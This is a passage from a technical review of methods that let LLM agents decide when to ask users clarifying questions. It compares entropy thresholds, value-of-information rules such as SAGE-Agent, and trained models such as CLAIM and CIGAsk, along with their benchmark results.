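Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get closer to a fair test by giving both agents the same belief. One asks until the entropy of that belief is low enough, with a threshold tuned on validation data. The other, REVOIR, computes the value of information. On ambiguous factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the two asked almost equally often:

| Method | Questions | Correctness |
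|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary prompting with reasoning | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 |

REVOIR beat the tuned threshold by about two points, but ordinary prompting with no threshold came within half a point of REVOIR. REVOIR also picks the best of five questions, so part of its small lead may again come from better questions.

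A larger difference appeared when the researchers let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. A guess is then less risky, and a wrong one is sometimes the easiest way to find out what the user wants. REVOIR needed between two and four questions and corrections per conversation. The entropy threshold led to 12, with lower correctness, because it doesn't adjust when mistakes become less serious. This is the clearest example of that problem in these experiments.

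Value-of-information rules don't always pick better questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares its own version of such a rule with an agent with a limited budget of interruptions. When both had the same budget and asked about equally often, the value-of-information agent's reward was 4.5 points lower. But that version measures how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not how much it would raise the reward, so it leaves out the stakes, which are the main reason to compute a value.

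### Looking only one question ahead

Like the simple cost formula, the VoI formula assumes that the agent acts after one answer, so it can badly undervalue early questions in a long exchange.

A yes-or-no question can at most double the agent's chance of guessing right. With 100 equally likely animals, the first question raises that chance from 0.01 to 0.02, so it is worth 0.01 points. At *c* = 0.05, an agent that followed the formula exactly would therefore ask no questions. Yet seven questions that each halve the field would identify the animal and subtract only 0.35 points, for a net score of 0.65. The 15 diseases don't pose this problem, because the first question is worth 10/15, or about 0.67 points.

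The formula also gives good and bad first questions the same value. "Is it a mammal?" might split the animals 50 to 50 and "Is it a zebra?" splits them 1 to 99, but both are worth 0.01. Information gain, the expected fall in entropy, would be higher for the first. In the medical game, the prompt compensates by instructing the model to write questions that roughly halve the remaining set.

Dong and colleagues' agent kept asking about animals, probably because it was overconfident. In their alpaca example, the model had learned only that the animal was a mammal, and the program valued the next question at 0.26. Since a yes-or-no question can at most double the chance of being right, the model must already have given some animal a probability of at least 0.26, or 0.13 if "maybe" counts as a third answer. Either probability is high for one mammal among dozens. Overconfidence may therefore have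 partly offset another error, and a better-calibrated model could have stopped sooner and scored worse.

Later in an exchange, overconfidence has the opposite effect, because an agent that is too sure of its best guess undervalues further questions.

The same assumption causes trouble when a request lacks two details. Suppose a user orders a replacement filter for an appliance that comes in two models, each with an early and a late version. Filter 1 fits the early version of model A and the late version of model B, and filter 2 fits the other two. The agent has a 50% chance of choosing the right filter if it learns only the model or only the version, and a 100% chance if it learns both. An agent that looks only one question ahead therefore calculates no benefit from asking either question.

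*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) proves that this failure is general. If no set of fewer than *k* answers gives any information about the right decision, then looking fewer than *k* questions ahead makes every question appear worthless. In a task designed so that answers were informative only in combination, searching to the full depth scored 0.44 points higher than stopping one question short, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a less extreme benchmark, looking three questions ahead instead of two added only 0.04.

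Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation required. With five candidate questions and two answers each, there are 10 branches after one question, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. Sengupta's method for reducing this computation scores each question by what it reveals about the hidden cause, such as the exact appliance, rather than about the decision. "Which model?" then has a positive score even though it doesn't yet favour either filter. Combined with a limited search, this method came within 0.003 points of full three-question lookahead on the benchmark, with about a twelfth of the computation. However, its performance depends on how the designer describes the hidden cause. In one small example, adding an irrelevant detail to the description cut the agent's earnings to zero.

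In animal-guessing games, the loss from choosing questions one step at a time seems small. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) simulated games with GPT-5 and compared choosing the first question for its immediate information gain with choosing it for the gain over two or three questions. After two questions, about 28.0 animals remained with the one-step choice and 25.8 with the two-step choice. After three, about 20.3 remained with the one-step choice and 18.0 with the three-step choice. However, these games tested only which question to ask, and the formula's larger problem is deciding when to stop asking.

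Dong and colleagues' patient example shows how that can go wrong. The program estimated the value of the next question at 0.34 points after the second answer and 2.15 points after the third. If each question had cost 0.5 points, the agent would have stopped after the second answer and missed the most valuable part of the conversation.

### What the designer still has to set

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold, but it still needs *c* and a utility for every outcome, in the same units. In the experiments, these values came from the scoring rule, so the agent had the exact values used to grade it. Someone who deploys a travel agent has to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one wrong ticket. That decision depends on the user rather than on a model's confidence score, so it should still apply if the model changes.

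The cost of asking may not be constant. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to the tenth question as to the first, which they describe as a simplification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) adds that their framework, like several others, implies that a clarification's value depends on when it comes but doesn't measure that effect.

People's behavior may not reveal the costs either. In an experiment reported in *Act or Clarify?*, 118 participants rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out a request, such as getting a pot from a cabinet. Having two cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, and a third cabinet did not raise it further. Making a mistake more costly raised it by only 4.5 points, so a designer would learn little about the costs from these ratings.

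Even when the true cost is known, it may not be the best value to give the agent. Dong and colleagues ran their method with *c* set to 0.01 and to 0.05, and reported how each version scored at both costs. The version with the true cost did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1 at a true cost of 0.05. On flights, the agent scored 0.28 when it assumed a cost of 0.01 and 0.25 when it assumed the correct one. In the guessing game, the scores were 9.10 and 9.07. The differences are small, but one would expect them if looking one step ahead undervalues questions. A designer could offset that by setting *c* below the true cost, which would make *c* a threshold to tune.

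Other researchers have already treated it as one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages that exceed a word limit. To show how REVOIR handles different trade-offs between correctness and effort, they ran it with many limits and afterwards picked the best limit for each trade-off. The original version of the rule in *Ask Less, Ask Better* also used a numerical cut-off, asking when the expected gain in probability exceeded 0.2686.

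Like confidence scores, value estimates can fail on unfamiliar data. Yılmaz and colleagues tested their routing model on requests to digital services, where the missing details could not change the decision, so every question was useless. At *c* = 0.02, the model asked for clarification on about 93% of them. Raising *c* to 0.10 lowered this only to 69%.

They fixed most of this by capping the value the model could assign to a question, instead of setting a new cut-off. For a calibrated model, no question can raise the expected probability of the right decision by more than 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This limit is 0.5 when two departments are equally likely and 0.18 when the split is 90 to 10, so a confident model can't assign a high value to a question. With the cap, the model asked about 8.6% of the requests at *c* = 0.02 and 4.8% at 0.10. On real customer-service conversations,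 hearing the customer's reply raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points where the capped model would have asked, and made no difference elsewhere.

The cap works only as well as the probabilities behind it, and those can be specific to a model. Sengupta found that answer probabilities learned from one language model's replies didn't transfer to another unless the planning accounted for both models. A designer who changes models may be able to keep the costs and utilities but has to recheck the probabilities.

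## SAGE-Agent: valuing questions about missing tool settings

An agent can take some of its probabilities from the tools it uses, which makes it less dependent on the model. To book a flight, for example, an agent calls a program with named settings, such as the date, cabin class and payment card. The program's description lists the values that many of these settings accept. In *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) present SAGE-Agent, which uses those lists to calculate the value of asking a question. The version published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026 reports the same main results.

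### A booking with two blanks

Suppose a user asks for a flight from London to Rome and gives neither a date nor a cabin class. SAGE's language model drafts one or more *candidate calls* and marks any setting it can't determine as unknown. The program then gives each setting a certainty:

- 1 if the setting has a value
- 1/*n* if it is blank and has *n* possible values
- 0.0001 (ε) if it is blank and the possible values are unlimited.

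The certainty of the call is the product of its settings' certainties. The cabin can be economy, business or first, so its certainty is 1/3. SAGE's travel tool treats the date as free text, so the date's certainty is 0.0001 and the call's certainty is about 0.000033.

A question's value is the agent's expected certainty after a full and truthful answer, minus its current certainty. This is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), a form of the value of information that counts only whether the agent makes the correct tool call. SAGE subtracts a penalty λ for each earlier question about the same setting to get the question's score. It asks the highest-scoring question unless that score is less than α times its current certainty, in which case it stops asking and executes the best call.

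With the published values of λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the conversation might go like this:

| The user says | Certainty | Score for asking the date | Score for asking the cabin | Score needed | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 0.000033 | 0.333 | 0.000067 | 0.0000033 | Asks the date |
| "Next weekend" | 0.167 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.017 | Asks the cabin |
| "Economy" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.05 | Stops asking |

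"Next weekend" leaves two possible days. Asking which one would raise certainty from 0.5 to 1, but the penalty for a second question about the date cancels the gain, so SAGE books with a 50% chance of getting the day wrong. If the model left the date blank, the call fails, and SAGE can then ask about the error. With λ at 0.45 or below, SAGE would have asked which day the user meant.

A question needs a lower score when the agent is less certain, which helps when several details are missing. A question about the cabin is worth almost nothing while the date is unknown, but it still meets the lower threshold. An agent that applied a fixed penalty per question and looked only one question ahead would have rejected it.

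### What the constants do

SAGE needs more constants than a plain threshold does:

| Constant | Value | Basis | Sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, charge for repeating a question | 0.5 | Researchers' choice; they recommend 0.2–0.5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| α, stopping rule | 0.1 | Researchers' choice; they recommend 0.1–0.3 | None |
| ε, certainty of a blank with unlimited values | 0.0001 | Stand-in for a very small number | None |
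| Certainty at which SAGE acts without considering a question | Not given | – | None |
| Maximum number of questions | Not given | – | None |
| Prior over tools | All equally likely | Assumption | None |
| Prior over a setting's values | All equally likely | Tool description | None |

Suri and colleagues report one set of values for λ, α and ε, which they used with both models and in all five domains of their benchmark. They don't break the results down by domain, so a value that suited file management but not travel would go unnoticed. The lists of possible values for the tool settings differ between domains. Someone had to write these lists for 92 tools, along with rules for updating them when, for example, the user registers a new card.

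The constant α is a confidence threshold in another form. If the best call is right with probability *p* and one question would settle the matter, SAGE asks when 1 − *p* ≥ α*p*, or

*p* ≤ 1/(1 + α).

With α = 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.91, unless the unpublished certainty threshold for acting is lower. Under the simple cost formula, a cut-off of 0.91 means treating a wrong call as 11 times as bad as a question, whether the call buys a ticket or displays a car's fuel level.

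Raising α to 0.3 lowers the cut-off to 0.77, so SAGE asks less often. The paper's appendix, however, associates a large α with more questions and suggests choosing the value by how critical the task is. A designer following this advice who raised α to make an agent more careful would make it guess more often.

The penalty λ has no effect on the first question about a setting. The EVPI is always below 1, so λ = 0.5 allows at most two questions about the same setting and λ = 1 allows only one. Suri and colleagues tested λ with GPT-4o on 70 tasks of each type. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18–27%, depending on the type, and changed the accuracy measures by less than 3%. Without the penalty, SAGE must often have asked about the same settings more than once. A clear answer should have reduced the value of asking again to zero, so λ may partly compensate for answers that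 the program failed to interpret.

Equal priors make SAGE ask more than it should when users usually choose the same option. If 95% of a company's bookings are in economy, an agent can guess economy with 95% confidence, which is above the 0.91 cut-off. SAGE still gives economy a probability of 1/3 and asks.

A more serious weakness is that SAGE treats any value the model fills in as certain. If the model invents a date instead of leaving it blank, the call gets a certainty of 1 and SAGE executes it. Suri and colleagues say that their method separates what the user left out from the model's own uncertainty, but the model still determines which settings are blank. Newer models don't always detect a missing value either. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested several on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with a value removed from the user's request. They correctly chose whether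 to act or hold back between 70% and 82% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 81.8%.

The published pseudocode would wrongly give a lone candidate a certainty of 1, however many settings the model leaves blank, because it rescales the candidates' certainties to add up to 1. The main text describes the method without this rescaling.

### Results on ClarifyBench

Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a benchmark of 716 tasks in document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file management. Some requests are complete, some lack details, and some are impossible, such as a flight to an airport that doesn't exist. (The published counts for the three types add up to 652.) For the document tasks, the researchers hid up to three settings of a successful tool call and had GPT-4o rewrite the request without them. A language model simulates the user and answers only what the agent asks.

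The comparison covers four other agents. One is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting and here has a tool for asking questions. Another adds the tool descriptions to ReAct's prompt. ProCoT reasons about possible ambiguities before it acts, and Active Task Disambiguation samples possible solutions and picks questions that distinguish between them. *Coverage* is the share of tool calls that the agent made with the right settings.

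| Agent | Coverage, details missing, GPT-4o | Questions per task | Questions per task, complete requests | Coverage, details missing, Qwen2.5-14B | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 | 40.3% | 1.78 |
| ProCoT | 54.3% | 2.07 | 2.14 | 52.5% | 1.89 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 | 2.94 | 43.0% | 2.45 |
| ReAct with tool descriptions | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 | 51.1% | 2.07 |
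| SAGE | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 | 54.6% | 1.41 |

The abstract reports 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks. These are relative gains with GPT-4o, equal to 4 percentage points over the best baseline and 17 over the worst. With Qwen, the relative gains are 4–35%. The abstract also reports that SAGE asked 1.5–2.7 times fewer questions, but the 2.7 comes from the complete requests. On ambiguous tasks, the range is 1.5–2.5 with GPT-4o and 1.3–1.7 with Qwen.

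Putting the tool descriptions in the prompt accounts for about three-quarters of SAGE's gain in coverage over plain ReAct, with both models. The rest of the gain is less certain. If the published spreads are standard deviations across tasks, SAGE's 4-point lead with GPT-4o is a little under two standard errors, and its 2-point lead over ProCoT with Qwen could easily be chance. The drop in the number of questions with GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from combining questions. In the flight example, asking for the date and the cabin together scores almost 1.0, more than either question alone, and the benchmark would count it as one question.

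SAGE asked fewer questions overall than ReAct with tool descriptions, but it wasn't much better at telling when a request was missing details. With GPT-4o, SAGE still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was complete, 78% as many as when details were missing. For ReAct with tool descriptions, the figure was 82%.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SAGE with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. SAGE raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 21.1%, which amounts to about two more tasks out of 115 in retail and three more out of 50 for an airline. It also increased the number of steps per task from 28.9 to 34.5. Another agent that asks clarifying questions, Ask-before-Plan, reached 23.6% with 23.5 steps per task.

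An agent should often look up missing information instead of asking the user for it. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps in τ-bench by where the missing information was, and 89.1% concerned facts that the agent could look up, such as a ticket number. Their agent therefore estimates uncertainty about the user's goal separately from uncertainty about the facts, and it reached a success rate of 28.2%. Each estimate needs its own threshold, and they set the two thresholds by trying many values on 240 labelled steps. They kept the same thresholds for a newer version of the benchmark, and their agent had the highest average success rate on both versions.

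SAGE's decision rule did much worse in *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the rule, without the rest of the system, to ToolSandbox, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. The rule overrode the underlying agent at every decision, lengthened the tasks and scored 0.15 lower than the paper's own controller on a scale from 0 to 1. Constant intervention may explain much of the poor result, because the paper's controller also made the agent worse when it was allowed to intervene throughout.

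### "Clarify, Abstain or Answer?"

Baan and colleagues use a decision rule stated in words instead of a numerical cut-off. Their program samples ten answers to a question from a model, then gives them to the same model in a new prompt. The model should answer if the samples largely agree, ask for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and decline if they contradict each other on the facts.

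They tested three versions of this prompt with six models on AmbigQA. The best version for each model raised accuracy on the questions it didn't decline by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about 3% of questions when they got only the question, without the samples or the instructions on when to do either.

The prompt's wording needed tuning, much as a threshold does. Between the simplest prompt and the most detailed one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 40.8%, while OLMo3-7B's rose from 39.8% to 52.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied by only 1.4 points. Using the simplest prompt for every model would have reduced the average gain from 18.5 to 16.0 points. Baan and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same questions on which they report results.

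The models' decisions to ask were barely related to whether a question was ambiguous. Depending on the model, 55–64% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52–55% of those it answered directly. Models sometimes attributed their own errors to ambiguities that didn't exist. For example, when the samples named different actors for one role, a model might ask which film adaptation the user meant, although there was only one.

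### Settings that can be listed and goals that can't

SAGE can't make that mistake with a setting whose possible values it knows, because it takes the alternatives from the tool rather than from the model's guesses. If a user has registered only one payment card, a blank card setting has a certainty of 1, so a question about it isn't worth asking. Checking the available values can also prevent harmful questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent on a website asked which year the user meant, although the site had data for only one year, 2024. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, and all four attempts failed.

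Such lists cover only part of what users want. "Find me a relaxing holiday" has no fixed set of interpretations, and even a complete booking call doesn't record that the user would rather take the train. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the exact calculation impractical for open-ended goals because it would have to cover every possible goal and reply. They instead train a model to write informative questions.

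REVOIR, the value-of-information agent from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model propose a few possible goals and rate how well each fits the conversation. If the true goal isn't among them, the calculated value of a question can be too high or too low. On a cooking benchmark where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the estimates improved substantially when the program split the goal into separate preferences and updated each one independently. REVOIR then satisfied 49.5% of preferences for unfamiliar users, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. It satisfied 56.0% when the prompt included other users' preferences as examples.

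## CLAIM and other trained models: the threshold moves into the training data

The agents described so far decide when to ask by comparing a score with a cut-off while the user waits. Developers can instead train a model to make the decision, which removes the need for a cut-off at run time. *CLAIM* (August 2026) uses an entropy threshold of 0.45 to help label training examples, then trains a small model on the labels. It uses this threshold throughout, without tuning it for any particular dataset, which makes it the main case for a single threshold that works widely.

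### From five answers to a label

CLAIM builds its training data in these steps:

1. Five language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, each answer the request once.
2. The program groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If it is at least 0.45, the first verdict is that the request needs clarification.
3. A second judge, a reasoning model, reads the request itself and decides whether important information is missing.
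4. If the two verdicts differ, a third model sees the evidence for both and decides.
5. For each request that needs clarification, a model writes three candidate questions and plays the user who answers them. The five models then answer the request again with each reply in view, and the program keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

The second judge should catch cases where entropy is misleading: requests with many good answers, such as one for gift ideas, and incomplete requests that all five models interpret the same way.

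The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 labelled requests. They first trained it to imitate the chosen outputs, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and shifts towards those that best match the labels. Labelling a request takes up to 25 calls to language models, but the trained model asks or answers in a single run.

The paper's appendix uses the natural logarithm, so five answers can give these entropies:

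| How the five answers split | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.33 |
| All different | 1.61 |

Any split among the five models exceeds 0.45, so the threshold flags a request unless all five agree. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.50 would produce the same labels. The researchers chose a value just below 0.50 so that a single dissenting model would count as a weak sign of ambiguity, and they rely on the other judges to correct borderline cases.

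This reason depends on the number of models, not the data. With ten models, a 9–1 split has an entropy of 0.33, so a threshold of 0.45 would not flag a request when only one model disagreed. Requiring unanimity is also strict. If each of the five models had an independent 10% chance of departing from the usual answer to a complete request, the rule would flag 41% of such requests (1 − 0.9⁵).

### What the threshold contributes

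The researchers tested CLAIM on three datasets: ClariLM-test (2,000 synthetic requests), IN3 (108 instructions for agents, most of them vague), and CLAMBER (about 3,200 general questions). The next table compares the share of requests that need clarification with the share that the entropy step flagged.

| | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need clarification | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
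| Flagged, one answer from each model | 77.8% | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| Flagged, repeated answers from one model | 53.9% | 34.3% | 31.0% |
| Needed arbitration | 46.6% | 27.8% | 37.2% |

The threshold flags too many requests in two datasets and too few in the third. On IN3, sampling one model repeatedly instead of using several models more than halves the share of requests flagged, so the effect of a given threshold depends on where the answers come from.

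In the training data, the two judges disagreed on 52.4% of requests, about as often as if each had tossed a coin. The threshold also never determined a label by itself, because when the judges agreed, the second judge alone would have given the same label, and when they disagreed, the third model decided.

To measure what each part adds, the researchers trained the same Llama model on different versions of the labels. The table gives the share of requests for which each trained model correctly decided whether to ask.

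| | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Trained on entropy labels | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Trained on the second judge's labels | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Trained on arbitrated labels | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| CLAIM (arbitrated labels, then reinforcement learning) | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

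With entropy labels alone, the model did worse on CLAMBER than it had before training, and slightly worse than chance. Arbitration raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points over entropy labels alone, and reinforcement learning added another 2 to 3. The trained model even beat the labelling pipeline, which was right on 72.0% of ClariLM-test, 85.2% of IN3 and 59.6% of CLAMBER when run directly on the test requests. Perhaps the model learned the general pattern in the labels without copying all of their errors.

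CLAIM's results therefore provide little evidence about whether a threshold of 0.45 transfers. They show that a model trained on arbitrated labels can make reasonable decisions on three kinds of request it wasn't trained on. For comparison, a model trained on IN3's own examples scored 89.8% on IN3 but only 74.4% on ClariLM-test and 56.0% on CLAMBER. ClariLM, an earlier method trained on about 120,000 examples, scored within about 3 points of CLAIM on every dataset.

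The trained model still has a tendency to ask, which varies by dataset. CLAIM's published accuracy and F1 imply that it asked needless questions for 20% of the complete requests in ClariLM-test, 44% of those in CLAMBER and 6 of the 13 in IN3. On IN3, it made the right decision for 94 requests, one fewer than a program that always asks would.

### CIGAsk: a reward for asking at the right time

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, from September 2026, describes CIGAsk, which uses no entropy cut-off. It trains Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on questions that annotators have already labelled as ambiguous or clear. The reward has three parts:

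- the overlap between the model's final answer and the right one, from 0 to 1
- a reward for each clarifying question, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer according to a frozen reference model
- a bonus or penalty ρ that depends on whether the model asked.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +ρ | −ρ |
| Clear question | −ρ | 0 |

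The researchers set ρ to 0.3, so a needless question reduces the reward by as much as a drop of 30 points out of 100 in the answer's score. For needless questions, ρ works like the question cost *c*, but the model gains ρ when a question is needed, whereas *c* is subtracted either way.

The table of bonuses contains a hidden threshold. Suppose the model gives a probability *q* that a question is ambiguous. From this part of the reward, asking earns ρ*q* − ρ(1 − *q*) on average and not asking earns −ρ*q*, so asking is better when

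*q* > 1/3.

The cut-off is the same for every ρ. Changing ρ only changes how much the ambiguity label counts relative to the rest of the reward. The rest of the reward usually favours asking about ambiguous questions, because the replies improve the answers. A designer who wants fewer needless questions would need to change the ratio between the entries rather than ρ. If the penalty for a needless question were 3ρ, for example, the cut-off would rise to 0.6.

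The researchers compared three values of ρ on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. A separate test removed the bonus, which is the same as setting ρ to 0.

| ρ | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 68.1% | 17.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 78.9% | 18.8% |

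A bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 gave worse answers than no bonus. The researchers trained one model per setting and compared the values on the same questions they used for their main results, so the advantage of 0.3 may be partly luck. With only 16% of PACIFIC questions ambiguous, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions at ρ = 0.3 were unnecessary, but the answer score doesn't penalize them.

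The same value of ρ also worked when the researchers retrained the model on two other datasets, although for one of them they added a penalty of 0.03 per turn. But it didn't produce the same behavior in other models. Trained the same way on PACIFIC, Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 3.1% of clear questions and Zephyr-7B on 4.4%, compared with 26.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper advises anyone who deploys such a model to tune ρ again on their own data.

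The reliability of the simulated user affects the policy too. GPT-4o played the user in the main experiments. When a small Qwen model replaced it, the replies were consistent with the user's intent in only one of eight cases that the researchers checked, and the model trained with it asked about just 46.2% of ambiguous questions. Asking less is sensible here, since the cost formula also leads to fewer questions when answers are less likely to help. But it means that a policy trained with a very reliable simulated user may ask real users too often.

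### Rewarding information instead of labels

CIGAsk needs a label for every training question. Deng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026, need the user's true goal instead. They trained a *clarifier*, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, to watch a customer-service agent and step in with questions. Its reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) [log *P*(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | conversation)],

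where *L* is the number of tokens in the written goal. If the exchange makes the true goal more probable, the clarifier gets a positive reward. If it says nothing, the reward is 0.

The implied threshold is an expected gain of zero, with no deduction for the user's time. Needless questions can still lower the reward because, as Deng and colleagues found, irrelevant exchanges tend to make the goal less probable. After training, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2.

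They trained it on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested it on other retail tasks and on airline tasks, which use different tools. The table shows success rates averaged over five agents.

| | Retail, 115 tasks | Airline, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 22.8% | 24.5% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as clarifier | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Trained clarifier | 24.2% | 29.9% |

The gain was larger in the unfamiliar domain, and all five agents improved there. But 5.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than three airline tasks per agent. The smallest agent also had little room to improve, since even the full request raised its average success rate only from 15.4% to 18.0%.

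The choice of reward seems to affect how well the training transfers. When Deng and colleagues replaced the information gain with a language model's rating of each question, the clarifier did equally well on retail tasks, with a success rate of 18.3% for the smallest agent. On airline tasks, the success rate was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain version and 14.3% with no clarifier.

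*InfoPO*, another ICML 2026 paper, rewards an exchange if the user's reply changes what the agent does next. This reward is closer to the value of information than Deng and colleagues' reward.

Suri and colleagues also used their uncertainty measure in the reward for training models, and report that the models needed fewer examples as a result. A reward based on an uncertainty measure also passes on the measure's assumptions. SAGE-Agent's measure, for example, treats all possible values of a tool setting as equally likely.

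Another reward accounts for what users can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions about software bugs before a coding agent starts work. They rewarded questions about the kinds of detail that most affected success, such as error messages, and questions that a typical user could answer. The agent then fixed 36.8% of the bugs, as many as with GPT-5's questions, and the user had to answer 3.0 questions per bug instead of 5.1. Because the model always asks at the start, it learned more about what to ask than about when to ask.

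### Agents that use their own judgement

Many agents have neither a threshold nor special training, only a tool for asking the user, and they decide when to use it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. From each of 300 software and database tasks, annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information that the agent could neither find nor guess. For example, a database request might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A language model plays the user and supplies a missing detail only if the agent's question targets it.

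Most of the gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. A trigger that scores the request once at the start would probably miss many of them too.

In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Questions that were relevant |
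|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
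| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap. An agent that found each of four gaps 60% of the time would find all four in only 13% of attempts. But the models also differ in how readily they ask, much as they do with an explicit threshold. On database tasks, Gemini found more than twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4, but a larger share of its questions were irrelevant. Asking well in one domain also didn't guarantee asking well in the other. Claude found far fewer gaps on software tasks than on database tasks, and the share of its questions that were relevant was half as large.

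Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With four gaps, a relevant question therefore added 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55 in total, so asking raised the expected reward whenever the question had more than about a 15% chance of being relevant (0.1/0.65). A user who dislikes interruptions would probably want a higher threshold.

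After training on 120 tasks from one domain, the model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller. This is the most direct evidence here that learning to ask questions in one domain carries over to another. However, the test covered only 30 tasks per domain, and every task in the benchmark has missing details. A model that had only learned to expect several gaps in every task would also improve in both domains, but it would ask unnecessary questions when a user's request was complete.

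Dividing the work between two agents can help without any training. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. They tested this design on software problems with details removed. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) summarizes the results from the revised version of the paper:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
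|---|---|---|
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% solved | 61.6% solved |
| Two agents | 69.4% solved | 69.4% solved |
| All details given | 70.4% solved | 72.8% solved |
| Tasks with a question, two agents | 68.8% | 87% |

Claude chose well when not to ask. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it asked nothing, and an agent unable to ask solved 77.6% of the same tasks. On the remaining tasks, asking raised success from about 44% to 66%, as calculated from the published rates. Every problem had details missing, so the tasks where Claude didn't ask may have been easy rather than fully specified.

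Kimi solved the same share of tasks as Claude but asked an average of 8.71 questions per task, compared with Claude's 3.06 on the tasks where it asked. Neither model had a numeric threshold to tune, but switching from one to the other would still have changed how often the agent interrupted users.

### When the cost of a question changes

A user who becomes busy can raise an explicit threshold in seconds. In a trained model, the penalty for asking is set during training, so changing it usually means training again. For the larger CIGAsk model, reinforcement learning took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors.

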